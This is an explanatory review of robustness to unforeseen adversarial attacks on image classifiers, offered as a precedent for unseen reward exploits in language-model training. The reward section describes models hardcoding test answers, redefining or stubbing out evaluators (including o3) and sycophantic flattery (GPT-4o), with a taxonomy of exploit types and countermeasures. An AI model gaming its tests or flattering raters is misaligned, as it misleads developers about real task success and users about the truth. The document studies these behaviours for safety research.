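# Robustness to unforeseen attack types as a precedent for held-out reward exploits

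## What are perturbation types, adversarial training and reward exploits?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct outputs when someone has deliberately altered its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which assign pictures labels such as "black swan". The standard defence is to train the classifier on attacked images. This helps against the kind of attack used in training, but often much less against other kinds. Since 2019, researchers have measured that gap, partly explained it and partly closed it.

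Developers of language models now face a similar problem. They train models with a reward that imperfectly measures what they want, and models find ways to score well without doing the task. Developers can train against the tricks they know, but it is much less clear whether this also protects them against tricks they have not seen. The image research is a natural place to look for a precedent.

### Adversarial examples

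An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model produce a wrong output. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported such inputs for deep networks. The altered images looked just like ordinary ones, and the paper had no firm explanation of how a network that does well on new images could fail on these.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple one. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect grows with the number of values even though each change stays tiny,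 and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a picture by moving each value no further than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

### Norms and perturbation types

To limit an attacker one needs a measure of how large a change is. Write the change as $\delta$, the attacked image minus the original. Three measures, all from the family of $L_p$ norms, dominate the literature:

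$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the L1 norm is the sum of all the changes. Suppose an image has only four values and the attacker changes them by a total of 8.

| Change to the four values | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
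|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | 8 | 5.7 | 4 |
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

These changes are all the same size under L1, but under L-infinity the concentrated change is four times as large as the spread-out one. An L-infinity limit of 2 therefore allows a small change everywhere but not a large change in any one place.

In a full-sized image the difference is much larger. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses pixel values from 0 to 255, with L-infinity limits from 1 upwards and L1 limits from 9,562.5 upwards. The smallest L1 limit lets an attacker change 37 of the image's 150,528 values by the full 255, which an L-infinity limit of 1 rules out. The L-infinity limit of 1 lets the attacker change every value by one, which adds up to nearly sixteen times the total change that L1 limit allows. So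 neither set of permitted images contains the other, and a model trained on one set has not been trained on the whole of the other.

A perturbation type is a family of allowed changes to an input. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes each type by a set $S$ of the perturbations an attacker may apply, such as all changes within some L-infinity limit, or small rotations and shifts. Kang and colleagues also used elastic deformation, which warps the picture by moving pixels along a smooth field, and a JPEG type, which limits the change in the coordinates that JPEG compression uses instead of in the pixels. A warp of a pixel or two may be hard to notice but still change pixel values greatly along sharp edges, which puts it far outside a small L-infinity limit.

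### Threat models

A defence needs a threat model, which states what it defends against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The attacker may know everything about the model, including its parameters (the "white-box" case), or may only be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Capabilities are usually defined by a distance measure $\mathcal{D}$ and a size limit $\epsilon$, so the attacker may submit any image $x'$ for which $\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon$. The limit is needed because a small change should not alter the true label, whereas an attacker with no limit could replace a swan with a dog, making "dog" the right answer.

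A claim of robustness holds only within its threat model. If a defender claims to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues would not count a successful L-infinity attack as a break of the defence. They still call such a result important, because it suggests that the system may be of limited use in practice. Their rule is fair for judging papers, but it gives little reassurance to someone who has to deploy the classifier, since real attackers can go outside the threat model. An unforeseen attack is one of a type that the defender did not use in building the defence.

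### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number that is high when the model's output is wrong. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

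where $\mathcal{D}$ now stands for the distribution of the data. It is easiest to read from the inside out. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker picks the allowed change $\delta$ that makes the loss as high as possible. The trainer then adjusts $\theta$ to bring down the average of these worst cases.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is usually intractable for a neural network, so researchers approximate it with an attack. The usual choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD. With an L-infinity limit it runs as follows:

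1. Start from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set: any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original goes back to the limit.
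4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and keep the final image.

In symbols, one round of steps 2 and 3 is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right)\right)$$

with $\Pi$ for the projection. (Despite its name, the procedure climbs the loss; it descends only on the loss with its sign flipped.) Leave the random start aside and take $\epsilon=8$ and $\alpha=2$. A value of 100 that the gradient keeps pushing upwards reaches 108 after four steps and then stays there, because each further step to 110 ends with a projection back to 108. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

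Adversarial training alternates between attacking the model and updating it. For each small batch of images, Kang and colleagues attacked the current version of the model, usually with ten steps, then updated its parameters on the attacked images only. The attacks therefore adapt to the model as it changes.

Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" adversary. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse points than PGD does inside the same set $S$, so "universal" refers only to methods of searching $S$. The objective contains no term for changes outside $S$. Driving it to zero would guarantee safety from every change in $S$, but if $S$ holds only small changes to pixel values, it would guarantee nothing about a warp.

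### Rewards and reward exploits

In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly writes responses to prompts, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a set of tests run on the model's code, a second model trained on people's preferences, or users clicking a thumbs-up button. In each case, the score is a proxy for what the developer wants.

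*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment that separates the proxy reward from the true reward. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. The problem is in one file and the test in another, and the model can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the problem as originally posed, and training never uses this reward. The paper defines reward hacking, the usual name for exploiting a reward, as a response that earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A reward exploit is then a way to get high reward in training without doing the intended task.

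The clearest example of a reward exploit is hardcoding the expected test outputs. A developer shows a model three tests and asks it to write a function that sorts lists. The model writes code that checks for those three lists and returns the expected answers. The function passes all three tests but fails on a fourth list.

A model can also tamper with the test itself. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong and colleagues (2025) told a model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but left a loophole that let the model define that function in its own code. If the model's version checks nothing, any solution passes. The evaluation organisation METR documented similar behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). While working on programming-contest problems, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 replaced the evaluator with a stub that always reported success. o3 earned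 no reward for this, because METR was testing the model, not training it. METR still calls the behaviour reward hacking because it believes the model learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over.

A model can also exploit its reward without code, by flattering the rater. When the reward depends on people's approval, agreeing with them can score higher than being right; *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that preference signals favour agreeable answers. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, by the company's account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), made the model validate users' doubts and fuel their anger to please them. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down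 clicks, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal. The definition in terms of a true reward of 0 or 1 fits sycophancy only loosely, because no check can settle exactly where courtesy becomes flattery. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* still counts sycophancy as reward hacking, under a broad definition in which the model gets high reward without following the developer's intent. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) studies sycophancy alongside test overwriting.

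Exploits that share a mechanism form an exploit type. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, sorts them into six:

- using answers that leak from files near the task;
- tampering with the code or state that determines the score;
- skipping required steps and forging their results;
- gaming a weak output parser or a proxy measure;
- tailoring the work to the visible checks, which covers hardcoding;
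- disrupting the evaluation so that it cannot return a bad score.

One run can fit several of these categories, so Thaman picks a main one by a fixed rule. The categories are less precisely defined than a perturbation bound such as $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$. For instance, some of the run_tests() functions that Wong and colleagues' model wrote hardcoded the answers to a few cases and then checked only those, which is both overwriting and hardcoding.

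### Countermeasures

Loopholes are common enough that Anthropic could assemble 80 production environments it knew to be hackable for *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). Developers have four main ways to respond. They can penalize exploits by lowering the reward whenever a monitor (a program or another model that looks for exploits) flags a response. They can filter the training data, either by removing exploits from the example solutions that a model imitates before reinforcement learning, as Khalifa and colleagues did, or by dropping flagged responses during reinforcement learning, as Wong and colleagues did. They can change the training prompts, most notably through inoculation prompting, in which the prompt asks for the exploit during training and the developer removes that request afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this method.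 Or they can close the loophole, for example by patching the scoring function each time a monitor finds an exploit, which METR suggests as a sturdier alternative to penalizing the model. Anthropic has already used inoculation prompting on the commercial models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, as *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes from the company's risk reports.

Most of these countermeasures depend on somebody recognising an exploit, whether a monitor has to flag it or a developer has to patch it. An inoculation prompt can be more general, but it still has to describe the unwanted behaviour in some form. METR therefore warns that a developer who has eliminated every exploit it can detect should not necessarily feel reassured.

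Suppose a developer knows of hardcoding (type A) and test overwriting (type B), and penalises both until they almost disappear. Type C, such as copying the answers from a file that the grader left readable, never appeared in training. The model may have learned to do the task as intended, in which case C should be rare too. It may instead have learned only to avoid A and B, or it may turn to C because that is now the easiest way to score. The developer's figures for A and B could look the same in all three cases. What can the developer infer about C from success on A and B?

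## How is robustness to unforeseen attacks measured, and what did the first tests find?

To measure robustness to unforeseen attacks, researchers train an image classifier against one perturbation type, attack it with the others and record how often it still gives the right label. They collect the accuracies in a transfer matrix, which has a row for each type trained against and a column for each type tested. If protection carries over to other types, accuracy is high along the whole row; otherwise, it is high only where the tested type matches the trained one.

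### The first large transfer matrix

In May 2019, Kang and colleagues published a comparison of how well models trained against one type of attack resist others. Earlier comparisons had used lower-resolution pictures and a single size for each attack. They used full-sized photographs from 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection, to train a common kind of network called ResNet-50. They tested five perturbation types: L-infinity, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic. Each type came in six or seven sizes, each double the one before, for a total of 32 attacks. They trained models against each type at a range of sizes and tested every model against all 32 attacks.

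For each image, the attacker tried to make the model give one wrong label, picked at random from the other 99. During training, the size of each attack varied at random between zero and a maximum, so a model "trained against L-infinity 8" was trained on changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, many of them smaller. The test attacks ran for 50 steps (100 for elastic), compared with 10 in training (30 for elastic), because an attack that stops too early makes a model look more robust than it is. Kang and colleagues were not confident that even their longer elastic attacks found the worst possible warp, so the accuracies under elastic attack may be somewhat too high.

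The clearest failure of transfer was in the models trained against elastic attacks, which warp the image. As the size of the elastic distortions used in training rose to 4 and beyond, accuracy under strong elastic attacks generally went up, but accuracy under all the other attacks went down.

More encouragingly, models trained against L2 attacks did only slightly worse under L-infinity attacks than models trained against L-infinity, and they did better under every other attack type. This gave practitioners a reason to reconsider training against L-infinity, which was then the most common choice.

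### Why a single attack size misleads

The sizes of different perturbation types have no common unit. An L-infinity size is a change in pixel values, while an elastic size is a distance in pixels. If a model withstands an L-infinity attack of size 4 but fails against an elastic attack of size 4, the elastic attack may just have been stronger.

Even within one type, the choice of size can decide which model looks best. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a small network at several L-infinity sizes on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Its accuracies, in percent, were:

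| Training size | No attack | Attack of size 1 | Attack of size 4 | Attack of size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

The four models rank in exactly the opposite order under the weakest attack (size 1) and the strongest (size 8). Light training would therefore look best in a test at size 1 alone and worst in a test at size 8 alone.

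Kang and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen between types. They deliberately left the small L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large L-infinity and L2 attacks out of their matrix. In the trimmed matrix, the L1 attack looked stronger than L-infinity, L2 and JPEG, and training against other types seemed to give almost no protection against elastic attacks. Both impressions were false. When the small elastic attacks were restored, training against the other types did protect against them.

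They therefore proposed a rule for each end of the range of attack sizes. The smallest attack should be so weak that a model trained against it is about as accurate on clean images as an ordinary model. The largest should either substantially reduce the accuracy of a model trained against it or distort the image enough to confuse people. They also drew only conclusions that would hold however the sizes were labelled. The harm from elastic training, for example, appeared under the other attacks whatever their size, so that finding doesn't depend on which L-infinity size is treated as equal to which elastic size.

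### ImageNet-UA and its scores

A matrix of 32 columns is hard to use for comparing defences, so in August 2019 much of the same team turned it into a benchmark, ImageNet-UA (short for "unforeseen adversaries"). *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the benchmark, was later thoroughly rewritten with new attacks and a new score. The original scores still show most clearly what training on one attack type does.

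In that original form, defenders could train against L-infinity and L2 attacks but had to keep six other types for testing: L1, JPEG, elastic, fog, snow and Gabor. For fog, the attacker adjusts the settings of a computer-graphics algorithm that draws random mist. For snow, the attacker controls the flakes drawn over the picture. Gabor noise is a pattern of small striped patches. The attacker optimises all three patterns against the model, so they are much harder for it to handle than ordinary bad weather.

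The scores compare a model with one that had the advantage of training on the test attack. Adversarial training accuracy, or ATA, is the best accuracy under attack $A$ at size $\varepsilon$ that a standard network reaches when its trainers know about $A$:

$$\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)=\max_{\varepsilon'}\ \mathrm{Acc}\left(A,\varepsilon,M_{A,\varepsilon'}\right)$$

Here $M_{A,\varepsilon'}$ is a ResNet-50 trained against $A$ at size $\varepsilon'$, and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is its accuracy in percent. The maximum is there because the best training size need not equal the test size. For a model $M$ that someone wants to evaluate, Unforeseen Attack Robustness adds up its accuracy at six sizes and divides by the sum of the ATA values:

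$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The mean over the six test-only types is mUAR:

$$\mathrm{mUAR}(M)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{A}\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)$$

The table below uses the elastic attack as an example. The ATA values come from the benchmark, and the second row is for a hypothetical model that was never trained on warped images.

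| Elastic size | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| Invented model | 82 | 74 | 45 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 225 |

Its UAR is $100\times 225/402.3$, or 55.9. It does almost as well as a purpose-trained model against slight warps but far worse against strong ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 with no adversarial training had an elastic UAR of 24.9, so its six accuracies added up to only about 100 points.

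OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), which announced the method, explains that a UAR near 100 means a model does about as well against an attack as one whose designers knew the attack. A model with that score can still often be wrong, since at elastic size 16 even the model trained against that attack is wrong more than three times in four.

Dividing one sum by another also gives more weight to weak attacks. The four smaller L-infinity sizes account for 310 of the 363 points in the denominator, while the strongest JPEG attack, with an ATA of 1.1, adds almost nothing. There is good reason to use sums, because if the score averaged six separate ratios, a model that got 2.2% right under that JPEG attack would earn 200 for it. But UAR mainly measures robustness to weak and medium attacks, so a model with a good UAR can still fail under strong ones.

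### Calibrating the attack sizes

The six sizes have to cover a comparable range of difficulty for each attack type. For CIFAR-10, the benchmark's designers started with a very small size and kept doubling it until even a model trained against the attack fell below 40% accuracy. They set a lower cut-off for ImageNet because it has more classes, so random guessing succeeds less often. OpenAI also advised using only sizes at which people can still recognise the image. That seems to have set the limit for fog, where a model trained against the attack still reaches 64.7% accuracy at the largest size.

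Calibration against trained models also matters because an attacker with a large allowance uses it only against a strong defence, since a small change is enough to fool a weak one. OpenAI illustrated this by applying the same strong attack to a photograph of an espresso maker against two models. The attack visibly distorted the picture when the model was strongly defended, but left it close to normal when the model was undefended. Somebody who judged the attack only by pictures made against an undefended model would think it much milder than it is.

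*Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders, 2020) calibrates differently, adjusting one adversarial and six random perturbations until each lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy by ten points. This method is simple, and it matched the drops closely, with a standard deviation of at most 0.26 points within each dataset. But perturbations that are equally hard for an undefended model need not be equally hard for a defended one, and using a single size per type leaves the problem in Hou and Liu's table unsolved.

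### What training against one type achieved

The central experiment on ImageNet-UA increased the strength of L-infinity training in steps and compared scores against L-infinity attacks with scores against the six attack types held out for testing. It did the same with L2 training.

| Trained against | Accuracy on clean images | UAR on L-infinity | UAR on L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
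| L-infinity 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Both scores rose up to a training size of 4. Between sizes 8 and 32, UAR on L-infinity rose from 82.6 to 88.1, with a peak at 16, while mUAR fell from 42.2 to 31.8. A developer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have seen an improvement and shipped a model that was worse against everything else. Even protection against L2, the attack in the table most similar to L-infinity, fell by 30 points.

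The type of attack used in training affected the scores, as well as its strength. The model trained at L2 4,800 was less accurate on clean images than the one trained at L-infinity 32, but its mUAR was almost 19 points higher. Lost accuracy on clean images therefore can't fully explain why scores fall after strong training.

OpenAI described the same pattern for one pair of attacks. Hardening against L-infinity attacks at first raised accuracy under both L-infinity and L1 attacks. Further hardening barely changed the L-infinity accuracy but lowered the L1 accuracy.

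Some protection did carry over to held-out attacks. L2 training raised the mUAR from 14.0 for an undefended model to 50.7, so the best L2 model was, on average, about half as good as models trained on the attack being tested. Scores improved substantially for every held-out type except fog, including elastic, snow and Gabor, which look little like an L2 change. Training against L-infinity and L2 together hardly changed the mUAR from that of L2 training alone, and some methods without adversarial training brought smaller gains over the undefended model.

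These results are reasonably reliable for the attacks tested. The team found only minor differences when it repeated part of the matrix with different random seeds and all of it with shorter test attacks. The exact mUAR is less reliable because it depends on which six attacks the designers chose.

### More attacks and a simpler score

In the 2023 version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the L1 attack, kept versions of the other five held-out types and added more, for a total of nineteen attacks, all outside the $L_p$ family. They also moved from 100 classes to the full ImageNet. In each attack, a function takes the image and a set of hidden settings, such as the shape of wood-like rings drawn over the picture, and produces the attacked image. The attacker runs projected gradient descent on the settings instead of the pixels, within a limit on how much the settings can change.

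Eight of these attacks make up the main test: wood, glitch, JPEG, Gabor, kaleidoscope, pixel, elastic and snow. The rules forbid researchers to use any of them while building a defence. The other eleven are available for tuning a defence and for fuller evaluations.

Kaufmann and colleagues also dropped the comparison with purpose-trained models. Their new score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is just the mean accuracy over the eight attacks:

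$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

UA2 is computed at low, medium and high distortion levels, and the medium score is the one normally reported. It is easier to understand than mUAR and does not require training a reference model for every new attack. But unlike mUAR, a low UA2 score does not show whether the defence is poor or the attack is very hard for any model. UA2 and mUAR figures are not comparable.

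Kaufmann and colleagues asked people to label clean and attacked images to check that the attacked ones were still recognizable. The raters picked the correct label for 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. They did worst on the glitch attack, where they labeled 80.2% of images correctly and marked another 16% as corrupted or ambiguous, so a perfect score on glitch is probably out of reach. On each of the other seven attacks, people got at least 90% right, which leaves the models plenty of room to improve.

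The separate accuracies for three ResNet-50 models show how much an average can depend on one attack:

| Attack | No adversarial training | L-infinity training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
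| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| UA2 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because of the last row, but L2's whole advantage there comes from JPEG. Without JPEG, the averages are 10.4 for L-infinity and 10.2 for L2. Both trained models still stay well ahead of the untrained one, so the general finding that some protection carries over does not depend on JPEG. Neither kind of training gave much protection against Kaleidoscope or Gabor.

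The attacker also has to optimise, because a test that samples perturbations at random would miss the benefit of adversarial training. With the benchmark's settings left at random, the L2-trained ResNet-50 averaged 43.2%, worse than the ordinary model's 55.2%. With optimised settings, it averaged 13.9% and the ordinary model 1.6%. Gulshad and colleagues had already found in 2020 that adversarial training lowered accuracy under random natural perturbations such as blur and occlusion. Adversarial training can therefore protect a model against unforeseen attacks while making it less robust to unforeseen perturbations that no attacker chose.

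DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge number of unlabelled images without adversarial training, has the highest UA2 on full ImageNet, at 27.7. Against L-infinity attacks of size 4, it seemed to keep 15.3% accuracy under ordinary projected gradient descent, but a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. Switching to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with L-infinity training by only about five points. Since the eight UA2 attacks also use ordinary projected gradient descent, DINOv2's UA2 score may be too high as well.

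### Average against worst case

An attacker who can choose among attacks will pick the one a model resists least. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) therefore ranked defences by worst-case as well as average robustness, and the results are very different.

They tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks. The types include L1, L2 and L-infinity, elastic, two JPEG variants and small spatial shifts. There are also attacks that change colours and attacks with a limit on how different the picture looks according to a learned model of human perception. No model had trained on all of them. For each attack $P$, the benchmark divides a model's accuracy by the accuracy $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ of a small network trained on exactly that attack. The competitiveness ratio, or CR, is either the mean or the minimum of these 180 ratios:

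$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\frac{1}{180}\sum_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

The average version resembles mUAR but averages ratios, so strong attacks count as much as weak ones. The best model on the average ranking scored 67.76. The best score on the worst-case ranking was 3.30, achieved by a different model, which was trained against perceptual attacks.

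A worst-case score of 3.30 means that the model is right at most 3.3% of the time under at least one of the 180 attacks. Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. That attack can be defended against, since a small network trained on it is about thirty times as accurate. Union accuracy, the share of images on which a model withstands every attack, cannot exceed accuracy under the hardest single attack, so it is also at most 3.3% for the leader of the worst-case ranking.

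Dai and colleagues found that attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to defend against. The best model's average ratio was 38.48 on elastic attacks and 50.35 on small spatial shifts. When they trained a model for longer against perceptual attacks, its average ratio generally rose but its worst-case ratio fell, much as in the L-infinity experiments. Elastic attacks alone caused the fall. Extra training images also raised the average, to 69.14, but left the worst case about the same.

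MultiRobustBench has a further measure, the stability constant, for sudden drops between attacks of similar difficulty. If a defender trained against L2 changes of up to 0.50, a change of 0.51 should not be a disaster. The constant is the largest value, over pairs consisting of a known attack $P_1$ and a test attack $P_2$ whose difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points, of

$$\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

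where $s(P)$ is the error rate of a network trained on $P$. The idea is sensible, but the number is hard to interpret. The model at the top of the average ranking had a constant of about 1,901. Two attacks whose difficulties differ by a hundredth of a point would produce roughly that value if the model's accuracy differed by 19 points between them. A near-tie in difficulty can therefore dominate the result.

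### Where the scores stand now

The public MultiRobustBench site ranks defenses separately by average and worst-case performance. Existing defenses do respectably on average but very poorly against an attacker who can look for their weak point. More recent work mostly starts from that gap.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing defences against unforeseen attacks do not reach high robustness across attack types. It proposes updating a deployed model quickly whenever a new attack is discovered. Its formal target sets two limits on the model's loss, a looser one for a grace period after the discovery and a stricter one afterwards. In tests with twelve attack types, including the eight main ones from ImageNet-UA, the method improved on plain updating. Union accuracy on a combination of L2, spatial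 and colour attacks rose by 5.48 percentage points. This progress is useful, but it comes after the new attack is known, and the target accepts weaker protection until the developer has had time to respond.

Hou and Liu (September 2026) still describe gains across diverse threats as limited for every family of defences they review. Their own method gives the network the expected attack size as an extra input, which narrows the gap between different sizes of the same attack but does not address new types of attack.

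The benchmarks also leave most possible attacks untested. *Position* (2024), a paper on defending against new attacks, reports that the ImageNet-UA evaluations use only eight of the available attacks, at three strengths, to save computation. The paper sees a more basic difficulty in the fact that knowing which attack a defence withstands gives little idea of which others it will withstand. The transfer matrices record where protection carried over, but predicting whether it will carry over to an untried attack would require an explanation of why protection transfers.

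## Why does robustness to one perturbation type fail to carry over to another?

Two mechanisms account for much of the failure. First, different attacks leave different features of an image intact, so a model that learns to rely on features L-infinity noise cannot change may be relying on ones an L1 attack changes easily. Second, a model can cause the search used in training to miss images that fool it, while a different search can still find them. Researchers have also bounded how much worse a model can do, whatever the mechanism, when an attacker goes beyond the perturbations used in training.

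### Different attacks spare different features

A feature here is any quantity computed from the input that helps to predict the label. To see how attacks and features interact, Tramèr and Boneh analysed a task simple enough for proofs, which they took from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has $d+1$ values:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

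The value $x_0$ is a strong feature, since its sign alone gives the right label with probability $p_0$. Each of the others is a weak feature, a normally distributed number whose mean leans slightly towards the label. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=2$, the lean $\eta$ is 0.02, and the sign of a single weak feature is right only 50.8% of the time. The sum of the weak features has mean 200 and standard deviation 100 for a positive example, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time.

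There are therefore two good classifiers that look at entirely separate parts of the input. Now let an L-infinity attacker change every value by up to $2\eta=0.04$. The strong feature of a positive example drops from 1 to 0.96 at worst and keeps its sign. The weak features all shift together, which moves the mean of their sum from 200 to −200. An L1 attacker with a total allowance of 2 has the opposite strengths. Spread over the weak features, the allowance moves the sum by only 2, but spent on the strong feature it turns $+1$ into $-1$. If $p_0$ is 0.95, the accuracies in percent are:

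| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity, size 0.04 | L1, size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 |

One might hope that a cleverer classifier could combine the two and resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved that none can. Write $\mathcal{R}(f;S)$ for the error rate of a classifier $f$ against an attacker who picks the worst perturbation in $S$ for each input. Two perturbation types $S$ and $S'$ are mutually exclusive perturbations if every classifier $f$ satisfies

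$$\tfrac12\left(\mathcal{R}(f;S)+\mathcal{R}(f;S')\right)\ge\frac{1}{|C|}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of classes. With two classes the threshold is 1/2, which is the error rate of a model that always gives the same answer. (The definition fits two-class tasks best. With ten classes it would call two types exclusive if the average error could not go below 10%, which is hardly a hopeless position.)

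Their Theorem 1 covers exactly the attacks in the table, which are L-infinity changes of up to $2\eta$ and L1 changes of up to 2. For every classifier on this task, the error rates under the two attacks average at least 1/2.

The proof uses only one attack of each type. The first subtracts $2\eta$ from each weak feature of a positive example. The strong feature still looks positive, but the weak features now have exactly the distribution they have in negative examples. The second attack flips the strong feature of a negative example, an L1 change of 2. Both attacks produce inputs with the same distribution but opposite correct labels, so the classifier cannot distinguish the two cases.

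To turn this into numbers, let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that $f$ answers $+1$ on such a mixed input, and $p_{-+}$ the probability that it does so on the reverse mixture. Then

$$\text{accuracy under the L-infinity attack}=\tfrac12(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+})$$

$$\text{accuracy under the L1 attack}=\tfrac12(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-})$$

and the two add up to exactly 1. An attacker who picks the worst allowed change does at least as much damage, so the worst-case accuracies add up to at most 1. (In the table, they add up to 95% for the strong feature and 99.9% for the weak ones.)

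The conflict is not peculiar to L1 and L-infinity. Flipping the strong feature costs 2 under every norm, whereas the cost of shifting all 10,000 weak features by 0.04 depends heavily on how one measures it:

| Norm | Cost of reversing the weak features | Cost of reversing the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 400 | 2 |
| L4/3 | 40 | 2 |
| L2 | 4 | 2 |
| L4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| L-infinity | 0.04 | 2 |

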